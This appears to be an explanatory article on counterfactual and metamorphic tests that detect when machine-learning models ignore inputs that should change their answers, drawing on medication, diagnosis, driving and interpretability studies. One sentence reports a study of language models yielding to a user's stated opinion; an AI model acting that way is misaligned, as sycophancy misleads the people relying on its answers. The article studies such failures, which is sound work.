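# Detecting what a model wrongly ignores: counterfactual tests for missing sensitivity

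## What it means for a model to ignore something it should use

A machine-learning model can wrongly react to an input change that doesn't affect the correct answer, or fail to react to one that does. Counterfactual tests for missing sensitivity are used to find the second kind of error. A tester changes one thing in the input, works out how the correct answer should change, and checks whether the model's answer changes with it.

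A 73-year-old man has chronic back pain and weak kidneys. Doctors estimate kidney function by creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys clear a waste product from the blood. A prescribing rule for older adults lowers the dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, when clearance is below 30 mL/min. The rule requires a lower dose if the man's clearance is 20, but does not apply if it is 52. A model that lowers the dose in both cases is right at 20 and wrong at 52, and the kidney value has made no difference to its answer. A model that gives the full dose in both cases also ignores the kidney value, and would be more dangerous. The case with a clearance of 52 comes from the benchmark in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where Lingshu-32B, a language model built for medicine, lowered the dose.

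The kidney value is the *factor*, the part of the input that a test varies. The two versions of the patient form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two inputs that differ only in the factor, as far as the tester can manage. The *required change* is how a correct model's output must differ between the two. An *omission failure* occurs when the pair requires a change but the output stays the same or changes too little. A numerical output changes too little when, for example, a model cuts a dose by 5% although the rule requires halving it. The reverse error is *spurious sensitivity*, where the output changes although it should stay the same, for example because someone reworded the description of the back pain.

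Researchers have named omission failures several times over. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, split the errors of image classifiers and other deep networks into too much sensitivity to irrelevant changes and too much invariance to relevant ones. In work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) uses "insensitivity" for a model's tendency to repeat its original label on an edited sentence that closely resembles the first. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, wrote of "over-stability", and sorted their tests into Should-Not-Change and Should-Change edits. Crossing that distinction with what the model does gives four outcomes:

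| | Model's output changes | Model's output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output changes** | Response (right only if the new output is right) | Omission failure |
| **Correct output stays the same** | Spurious sensitivity | Correct invariance |

Neither row is much use alone. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs on which the answer should stay the same and 100 on which it should change. A model that prints "reduce tramadol" whatever the input passes all 100 invariance tests and fails all 100 required-change tests. Combining the rows into a single flip rate does not help either. A perfect model gives different answers on 100 of the 200 pairs, a flip rate of 50%, but a model that tosses a coin between two answers also has a flip rate of 50% on average.

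A network can exploit the gap without being constant. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, studied networks that pick out a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Joining an extra piece to the graph by two edges can change which of the original edges belong to the tree, but joining it by a single edge never does. They trained a network to ignore single-edge additions, and on small graphs the share of pairs with a wrongly changed prediction fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with accuracy essentially unchanged. Neither score showed that the network had also become less responsive to two-edge additions that did change the answer, with its response falling from 97.6% of pairs to between 66.0% and 79.0%. A tester who changed the answer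 by lowering the weight of an existing edge would also have missed this loss, because the network's response to that edit stayed near 99.5%.

### Why accuracy hides omissions

If 950 of 1,000 patients can take the standard dose of a drug and the other 50 cannot because their kidneys are failing, a model that ignores kidney function and always recommends the standard dose scores 95%. It is wrong for all 50 patients whose kidney function decides the answer. A second model that uses kidney function but errs at random on 7% of patients scores lower, at 93%, even though it gets 46 or 47 of those 50 right. Ignoring a factor lowers accuracy by exactly the share of test cases in which that factor overturns the default answer, so the rarer those cases are, the less the omission affects the score.

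A bigger test set from the same source does not help, because it contains the same 5%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. If most photographs of cars show a highway behind the car, a model can rely on the highway and score well on both its training data and held-out photographs from the same distribution. Such a model has both faults in the table, because it reacts to the highway, which should not matter, and can do so without using the car.

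Paired cases can show whether a model ignores information it should use. Hou and colleagues tested 28 language models on medication questions about fixed cases and about cases in which the researchers had changed patient information so that a rule started or stopped applying. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. Some of that gap could come from harder questions. Comparing the two directions of change is more informative because those cases match. The models averaged 57.7% when the patient's details triggered a warning and 37.1% when the details removed it. Even the best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered both cases correctly in only 48.3% of linked pairs.

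Diagnosis shows a similar pattern. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient stories so that a few key symptoms pointed to a different disease, leaving the rest of each story unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5, a frontier model when they ran the test, diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly but got both the original and the rewritten case right in only 15.8% of pairs. Only part of that difference is omission. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis on the rewritten case 51.9% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, then, it diagnosed about 54 of the original cases correctly. On the rewritten versions of those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis in roughly 28, which are omission failures, gave the right new diagnosis in 16, and changed to a different wrong answer in 10.

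### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced a version of this problem, which they call the oracle problem, long before language models. An oracle is any mechanism that tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, and many programs lack one because nobody can say in advance what the right output is. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a program's outputs against one another. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route from x to y on a large map. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from y to x must be the same, so a program that returns two different distances has a fault, even if we can't tell which distance is wrong.

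The property that links the outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program or model. Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) uses the textbook example sin(x) = sin(π − x), where the two outputs must be equal if the second input is π minus the first. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs f on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy R_o.

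R_o need not be equality. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) gives the example of a shop's search page, where adding a filter for the buyer's region must return a subset of the earlier results. The 1998 report also contains relations that require the output to differ. One of its programs looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program has a bug that makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6, so this test alone doesn't reveal the bug. The follow-up tests search for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, and the program reports both as missing.

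*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes metamorphic relations in which an edit to the input should either preserve some property of the output or predictably change it. A test for omissions is a relation of the second type. Testers write the first type more often. When Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, "equivalence" was the most common output relation and "difference" came second.

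### Where the required change comes from

One reason for the imbalance is that invariance tests are easier to justify. The tester needs to know only that the edit is irrelevant. The right answer then stays the same, so the tester doesn't have to know what it is. For an omission test, the tester must know that the edit will change the right answer, not just that it might, and preferably what the new answer is. For example, lowering a patient's creatinine clearance from 84 to 52 changes it by as much as lowering it from 52 to 20, but only the second edit crosses the threshold of 30. The tester must also know that nothing else in the input is enough to keep the old answer correct, a complication known as redundancy.

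If a test doesn't meet this standard, it raises false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their relations on three language models, inspected a sample of the apparent failures by hand, and found that only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much for a test expecting the same output or too little for a test expecting a different one. Three of the relations that require a different output had failure rates well above the 18% average for all relations: 39% for removing keywords, and 27% each for swapping in antonyms and adding a negation. These figures include cases where the edit didn't change the right answer, so they can't be used as rates of omission failure.

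A proof gives the strongest grounds for requiring a model's answer to change. Dong and Qin proved that if adding two edges changes any original edge's label, it changes exactly one, and they used an independent program to confirm the change in every pair. Few tasks outside mathematics allow such a proof, though physics and geometry sometimes come close. Adigun and colleagues tested simulated drones without having to specify the correct flight path. They required a drone to make at least one avoidance manoeuvre when an obstacle stood on its path, and required two drones on clear, separate paths to make none.

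Written rules come next, such as those Hou and colleagues took from published prescribing guidance like the American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria. They checked each rule against its source by hand and had experts review every question. The reviewers still agreed at first on whether a question was valid only 85.3% of the time, and the team dropped the questions they could not settle through discussion.

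Many language benchmarks instead rely on people or heuristics to assign a new label to the edited text. In MedEinst, for example, a language model rewrote the symptoms with the help of a medical knowledge base, and a pair of original and edited cases was kept if at least two of three judge models agreed that the new story pointed to the new disease. Four physicians then examined 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%. But to make the cases hard, Chen and colleagues kept only those in which the source data gave the true diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability, within 0.5%. If the original case is nearly a tie, a wrong answer on it is weaker evidence about the model, and the boundary between the two diagnoses is less sharp than the one at 30 mL/min.

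### Three causes of the same unchanged answer

Even a well-founded omission failure doesn't show where the factor was lost. Suppose a model computes a score for "reduce tramadol" and gives that answer whenever the score is above zero. The factor may be *not perceived*: the kidney value is in a blurred scan and never reaches the model in usable form, so the score is 3 for both patients. It may be *perceived but not used*: the model can state the value correctly when asked, but the score is still 3 for both. Or it may be *used but overridden*: the score falls from 3 at a clearance of 20 to 1 at a clearance of 52, but a strong default towards caution keeps it above zero. A tester who sees only the answers can't distinguish these cases, but they need different repairs. For example, a clearer scan won't help a model that can already read the value.

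Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, show that a model's accuracy can stay the same whether or not it recognises a speaker's frustration. They gave eight models that take speech directly the same 353 tasks in a neutral and in a frustrated voice. The answer to a mathematics problem should not depend on the speaker's mood, and for seven of the eight models the voice had no detectable effect on accuracy. But when the wording was neutral and the researchers asked about the tone itself, no model labelled the frustrated voice frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips, while human listeners classified the voice correctly in 65.3% of their judgements. The models recognised frustrated *wording* in 40–75% of clips and still answered as well as before. Luo and colleagues count only this second result as genuine robustness. If the same models ran a helpline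 that must pass upset callers to a person, their insensitivity to the voice would be an omission failure. It may be slightly too strong to say that the models did not perceive the frustrated voice, since the researchers found traces of it inside the two models they could examine internally.

The medication questions look more like the other two causes. Among wrong answers in which a model should have withdrawn a warning, 85.6% mentioned the changed patient information, and 69.8% kept the same choice of drug anyway. Mentioning a fact doesn't prove that a model used it, but these models had at least read it. Lingshu-32B's answer about the man with back pain is a clear case of overriding. The model noted the clearance of 52, wrote that "None of the above" was correct, then added a general remark about tramadol building up in patients with impaired kidneys, and chose tramadol. Chen and colleagues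 sorted GPT-5's diagnostic errors into similar categories. In over 35% of the errors, the model ignored the key symptom completely. When it acknowledged the symptom, it more often analysed it too little than explained it away.

Overriding is easier to isolate with images, because an experimenter can add the default and see whether the answer changes. *Prior Directions* (2026) starts with questions that models answer correctly from the picture alone, then adds a statement of what one would normally expect. Of the correct answers lost under such statements, 69% to 99% changed to the answer that the expectation favoured, which general confusion would not easily explain. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on pictures edited to break a familiar expectation, and reports the largest drop in counting. Its main setting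 also states the usual expectation in the prompt. Both results therefore measure how easily a stated default overrides the evidence in the picture, and the rate may well be lower without such a prompt.

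## Why an unchanged output can mislead: redundancy and interaction

If a tester removes a car from a driving scene and an automated vehicle plans the same path, the vehicle may still have taken that car into account. Something else in the scene may have been enough to produce the same path.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two cars approach. If the tester removes either car, the vehicle still waits for the other. A test that removes one object at a time would label both cars irrelevant, although they are the only reason the vehicle is waiting. Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore start from an empty scene and add one object at a time. The vehicle turns when the junction is empty and waits when either car is there alone,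 so both cars count as relevant.

Relevance here is the average distance, over the next five seconds, between the path a vehicle plans in an empty scene and the path it plans with one object in the scene. In two simulated cases, a car that forced the vehicle to slow down scored 6.1 metres, and a car that stopped and gave way scored 0.

### Adding, removing and the full two-by-two design

The left turn has four possible scenes:

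| Left turn | Car 2 absent | Car 2 present |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 absent** | turns | waits |
| **Car 1 present** | waits | waits |

A tester who removes cars starts in the bottom-right cell, and moving one step up or left still gives "waits". A tester who adds cars starts in the top-left cell, and moving one step down or right changes the output.

Adding something to the input can also miss an effect when the output depends on two things together. Suppose a vehicle is driving down a narrow two-way street. If a van is parked in its lane and nothing is coming the other way, the vehicle can drive round the van. If a car is coming but there is no van, the two pass each other in their own lanes. The vehicle has to wait only when both the van and the oncoming car are there.

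| Narrow street | No oncoming car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| **No parked van** | drives on | drives on |
| **Parked van** | drives on | waits |

Now removing works, because the vehicle drives on if either object is taken away. Adding either one alone to an empty street never makes it wait. The distance measure of Lusvarghi and colleagues would still register the van, because the vehicle steers round it, but the oncoming car would score 0, even though the vehicle waits for it when the van is there. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the influence of objects on one another to future work.

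Only a tester who fills in all four cells can handle both situations. Writing 1 for "waits" and 0 for anything else, the four outputs combine into a single number, the interaction contrast, which Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give in a more general form:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the left turn this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates redundancy. For the narrow street it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which means the two objects matter jointly. The value is 0 when each factor has the same effect whether or not the other is present. With two factors, the adding and removing tests share the two single-object scenes, so a tester who has done one test needs only one more run to complete the table.

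The extra run also helps to identify a vehicle that really ignores car 2, waiting whenever car 1 is there and turning whenever it isn't. If the tester removes car 2 from the full scene, this vehicle waits, just as a safe one would. If the tester removes car 1 instead, it drives into the path of car 2. The fault is an omission, but it looks like spurious sensitivity because the output changed when it should have stayed the same. Comparing the empty junction with car 2 alone exposes the omission directly, because the correct output changes from turning to waiting, while this vehicle turns both times.

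The same asymmetry affects experiments on the internal parts of a neural network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to copy a part's activity between a run on the original input and a run on an altered one. Putting altered activity into the original run tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting original activity into the altered run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and neither result implies the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran both kinds of experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, to sort its internal connections into "AND", "OR" and additive groups. As a check, they deleted connections at random. Deleting one connection from an OR group had little effect. In an AND group, deleting one did about as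 much damage as deleting two, while in an additive group the second deletion made the damage much worse.

### What it costs to test combinations

A scene with ten objects has 10 single removals, 45 pairs to remove and 1,024 combinations of present and absent objects. Testing the pairs isn't always enough. If three cars each force the vehicle to wait, removing any two of them changes nothing, so the test has to remove groups of three, and there are 120 of those.

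Software testers have an option that needs fewer tests, the covering array, which is a small set of tests in which every pair of factors appears in all four on-off combinations. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes one that covers ten factors in six tests. All ten factors are on in the first test, so every pair is tested with both on. Each factor is also on in exactly two of the remaining five tests. Five tests can be paired in exactly ten ways, so each factor gets a different pair of tests. Because their pairs differ, any two factors are each on in some test where the other is off. Together they are on in at most four of the five tests, so both are off in at least one.

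Using only six scenes has drawbacks. The tester must know the right output for each one, and needs further tests to find which factors caused a wrong output. The scene that omits a given pair of cars also contains four other objects, any of which might keep the vehicle waiting. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software in which testing all two-way combinations would have found 70% of faults, all three-way combinations 90%, and all six-way combinations every fault. Those figures come from conventional programs, and there is little reason to expect the same percentages for a neural network, which can combine hundreds of words or pixels in one decision.

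### Redundant causes and backups

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of a cause that most interpretability research uses. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still break if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

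Mueller argues that methods which alter one part of a network at a time will systematically miss such causes. Mueller adds that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a search that accepts a few misses for the sake of speed could overlook particular kinds of feature. When looking for omissions, every such miss is a false alarm, because the model appears to ignore something it actually uses.

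Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock then does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Mueller writes that removing parts one at a time will find the active cause but not the backup. That holds only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, removing the active cause changes nothing either. In practice the compensation is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study of language models in which backups restored about 70% of what the removed part had contributed.

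*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where less of the loss was visible. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, help produce that name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 11% (0.28 out of 2.57), because eight backup heads compensated. The paper also proves that measurements of single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup from a part with no function.

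Their solution is to remove the known active parts first, then remove each remaining part in turn and measure how much more damage this does than removing the same part from the intact model. Ranking heads by this difference placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, instead of doubling with each one, but the researcher has to know which parts to remove first. A tester can do the same with inputs, for example by removing car 1 from the T-junction scene and then testing car 2.

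Mueller cautions that simultaneous overdetermination, the Suzy-and-Billy case, may be uncommon in large language models. As of 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in one, and contributions inside these models usually add up, so each leaves some trace. The OR groups in GPT-2 small don't settle whether it occurs, because many of them appear to link backup heads and may be cases of preemption.

### Redundant evidence in real documents

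Redundancy in a model's input is easier to establish, because people can look for it. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searched long documents with charts and tables for repeated facts. In one document, the finding that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, then again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In a sample of questions from a standard long-document benchmark, 19.5% had at least one such copy outside the place the benchmark listed as the source. A language model did this labelling, and human reviewers who checked part of it found additional copies, which suggests that the true share is closer to 30%.

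Yuan and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol six pages containing both the listed source and a copy, and it answered 32 questions correctly. When they covered only the listed source, 30 of the 32 answers stayed correct, but when they covered every copy they had found, only 17 did. For 13 questions, then, covering only the listed source would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Across four models, this happened for 41% to 56% of the questions that the model had first answered correctly. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers.

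These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, on inputs chosen because they contained a copy, so they are not rates for documents in general. Some facts also remained visible in a figure or logo after the covering, which probably makes the reported effect too small.

In the experiment, covering one region shows whether that region is necessary, while covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Testers can easily confuse these two findings, and neither shows which copy the model read. Methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an answer can have the same problem when they work by removing parts.

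### When opposite effects cancel

An effect can also disappear when a tester averages over many cases. For example, a classifier that handles negation might rate "The food was good" and "The food was not bad" +1, and "The food was bad" and "The food was not good" −1. Adding "not" lowers the rating of "The food was good" by 2 and raises the rating of "The food was bad" by 2, so the average change is zero even though "not" reverses the rating both times. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, gives 2.

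Opposite effects can also cancel within a single case. Mueller retells an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder endangered the hiker but also made the hiker duck. The hiker would have survived without the boulder too, so someone who records only survival will find that the boulder made no difference. Similarly, recording only collisions in a driving test can hide that the vehicle braked for a pedestrian. Recording its speed would show the braking.

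### First-order and total effects

Variance-based sensitivity analysis handles both cancellation and interaction by varying all the factors at once. The tester draws each factor at random and independently, and asks how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. Write Y for the output and Xᵢ for one factor. The first-order effect measures how much the average output moves with that factor:

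Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total effect measures how much the output still varies, on average, when the tester fixes every other factor:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Homma and Saltelli introduced the total effect in 1996 because the first-order effect leaves out interactions, as *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains.

Suppose each car at the T-junction is present half the time. The vehicle then waits in three scenes out of four, so the variance of the output is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. It always waits when car 1 is present and waits half the time when car 1 is absent. The variance of those two averages, 1 and 1/2, is 1/16, so the first-order effect of car 1 is (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. The total effect of car 1 depends on the variance that remains when car 2 is fixed. That variance is 0 if car 2 is present, because the vehicle waits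 regardless of car 1, and 1/4 if car 2 is absent, because the output then depends only on car 1. The average is 1/8, so the total effect is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3.

The same calculation for other rules, again with each factor at either value half the time, gives:

| Rule | First-order effect of one factor | Total effect of that factor |
|---|---|---|
| Wait if either car is present | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wait only if van and oncoming car are both present | 1/3 | 2/3 |
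| "Not" reverses the rating of a review | 0 | 1 |
| Two equal effects that add up | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The output ignores the factor | 0 | 0 |

A first-order effect of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores a factor or that the factor matters only in combination with another. The total effect distinguishes these cases. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) recommends total effects for screening, since a factor with a total effect of zero has no influence. Because the first two rows are identical, these numbers show that there is an interaction but not which kind. The sign of the interaction contrast identifies the kind.

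Paired tests can also be used to calculate the total effect. In a formula given by Gao and Zhao, the tester redraws one factor, keeps the others fixed and compares the two outputs. When the output is 0 or 1, the total effect is half the flip rate divided by the variance of the output. At the junction, redrawing car 1 changes whether it is present half the time, and this changes the output only in the half of scenes without car 2. The flip rate is therefore 1/4, and dividing half of that by the variance, 3/16, again gives a total effect of 2/3.

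The result depends on which scenes the tester samples. If car 2 is in every scene, car 1 has a total effect of zero even for a safe vehicle. A large total effect also doesn't mean that the model responds correctly. A vehicle that turned into traffic and waited at empty junctions would have the same values as a safe one. For an omission test, it is useful to compare the model's values with those of the correct rule. Car 2 has a total effect of 0 for the vehicle that ignores it, but 2/3 under the correct rule.

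### Why independence does not establish invariance

Testers who have only a record of inputs and outputs can check whether a model gives an answer equally often with and without some factor. If it does, the answer is statistically independent of the factor. *Counterfactual invariance* is a stronger property, which requires that changing the factor would leave the output the same in every individual case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that invariance implies certain independences, but not the reverse.

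Their simplest example has one factor and one output, each either 0 or 1, so every case belongs to one of four types. The last two columns of the table below describe two populations that illustrate the problem.

| Type of case | Output if factor is 0 | Output if factor is 1 | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Copies the factor | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
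| Reverses the factor | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

If the factor is assigned at random, half the outputs in both population A and population B are 1, whatever the factor's value, so no amount of data on those rates could distinguish the two populations. Yet changing the factor would alter no outputs in population A and every output in population B.

More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are 0, which is the same for both values of the factor, and let λ be the share of cases whose output is 0 under both values. The share of cases that would keep their output is 1 − 2p + 2λ, and the observed rates allow any λ from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. When p is 0.5, that share can be anything from 0% to 100%. When p is 0.9, it must be at least 80%, because the other output occurs in only 10% of cases under each value, so at most 20% of cases can flip. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence by itself,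 without a rare output, sets no limit.

They also prove that, among discrete causal models with the required independences, the fully invariant ones form a set of measure zero. In the example, λ can take a whole range of values, but only λ = p gives full invariance. Because this result concerns the space of possible models, we can infer little from it about how often real software is invariant. A program that never reads a factor is invariant to it by design.

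A tester can run a model twice on the same case, changing only the factor. Apart from random variation between runs, comparing the two outputs shows which of the four types the case belongs to. A doctor can't determine a patient's type this way, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment.

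## Noise, controls and sample size

A language model can change its answer after an irrelevant edit, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the edited factor. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender words changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 14.9% of the questions, and paraphrasing one sentence changed them on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers slightly more often after the gender swap than after the paraphrase (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04).

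Yang and colleagues explain this with an idea from causal inference, the *compound treatment*. A tester can't change a patient's gender in a text without changing words, and different words for the same change ("she", "female", a woman's name) may affect the model differently. Each edit therefore tests gender and wording together, so "the effect of gender" has no single value. Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a benign edit of the same prompt.

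### Matching the size of the edit

The benign edit has to be about as large as the targeted one. On one yes-or-no question about patients, paraphrases flipped 6% of a model's answers when they changed 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the share of tokens each targeted edit changed, then had another language model paraphrase the original, up to 50 times, until a paraphrase came within half a percentage point of that share.

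MedPerturb used a set of 100 patient descriptions and reported that gender and writing style influenced models' advice. A later study re-examined this dataset using paraphrasing as a baseline. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. The four edits, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

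Even those five may be slightly exaggerated. Colourful rewrites often changed so much text that no paraphrase could match them, so they were compared with paraphrases that changed less. The gender results don't have this weakness, since 98% of their baselines were within tolerance. But with only 100 patients, the tests could easily have missed a small gender effect.

### Changes too small to flip an answer

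If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) compares the probabilities themselves. For a model that gives option k the probability P(k) before the edit and Q(k) after it,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

With logarithms to base 2, the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has a KL divergence of 0.073, and the reverse change has one of 0.101. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

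JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is 0.021.

For each patient, Yang and colleagues subtracted the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the targeted edit. Some prompts produce very different outputs after any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

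In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The gap was widest when nearly every answer was the same. On one question the smaller Llama model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, so few answers were near enough to the boundary to flip, although the probabilities could still move. However, KL and JSD need the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The next-token probabilities used here also mean little for long free-text answers.

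In an omission test, a model's answer can stay the same even though its answer probabilities shift. If raising the kidney value should reverse a dosing decision but only lowers the probability of "reduce the dose" from 0.95 to 0.85, the unchanged answer counts as an omission failure. The JSD, however, suggests that the model used the kidney value but other factors outweighed it.

### Correcting for random flips

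Yang and colleagues mostly examined factors that should not matter, where noise makes a model look biased. For factors that should matter, noise makes the model look more sensitive than it is. A model that ignores kidney function but flips 15% of its answers after any edit will appear to respond to it in 15 of 100 pairs.

A simple correction follows if each case either responds to the factor or ignores it. Let s be the share that respond and b the flip rate under benign edits. The responding cases all flip, and the remaining 1 − s flip at the rate b, so the observed flip rate is

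o = s + (1 − s)b, which gives s = (o − b) / (1 − b)

If 60% of answers flip and b is 15%, then s = 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. The model therefore ignored the factor in about 47 of 100 cases, rather than only the 40 in which its answer didn't flip, because about 7 of the 60 flips were noise.

The correction assumes that benign edits preserve the meaning. If some paraphrases change the right answer, b comes out too high and the model looks more insensitive than it is. The correction also assumes that the cases that ignore the factor flip at the same rate as the cases used to measure b, which is doubtful. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of language models by reordering the options of multiple-choice questions. The flips were concentrated on questions where a model's two leading options had similar probabilities. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which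 studies models that give in to a user's opinion, reports that mild disagreement had an effect about 40 percentage points larger near a model's decision boundary than on questions the model was certain about.

The resulting error can go in either direction. If the model is certain about most of the ignoring cases, their benign flip rate might be 5%, and s rises to 58%. If most are close calls, the rate might be 25%, and s falls to 47%. A tester can narrow that range by measuring b separately for confident and borderline cases.

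### Repeated runs and partial responses

The correction also assumes that a case which responds always flips. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a factor may only make an answer more likely. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness in a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, by running it ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases. Two runs disagreed 8.7% of the time, with the lowest rate for escalation to intensive care (2.2%) and the highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9%). The average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so one model's noise rate was a poor guide to another's.

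For a yes-or-no decision, let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of "yes" before and after the edit. Two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. They show that the expected flip rate between the two inputs is

½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The expected flip rate exceeds the average of the two noise floors by only the square of the change in probability. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a full dose from 0.3 to 0.5 for every patient. The two floors are 42% and 50%, their average is 46%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. With 46% as b, the simple correction would give an estimate that only 7% of cases responded, although the probability rose by 20 percentage points in all of them.

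Measuring the noise floor on the original input alone can be even worse. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the original floor is 48% but the expected flip rate is only 42%, so a real response produces fewer flips than rerunning the original input. Running both versions several times and estimating p₁ − p₀ directly is better.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero removes much of the noise. This eliminated inconsistent answers in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also change the result of an omission test. If there are two possible answers, a shift in the probability of one from 0.45 to 0.55 always flips the model's answer at temperature zero, while a shift from 0.55 to 0.95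 never does. Testing how a deployed system behaves therefore requires the settings it runs with.

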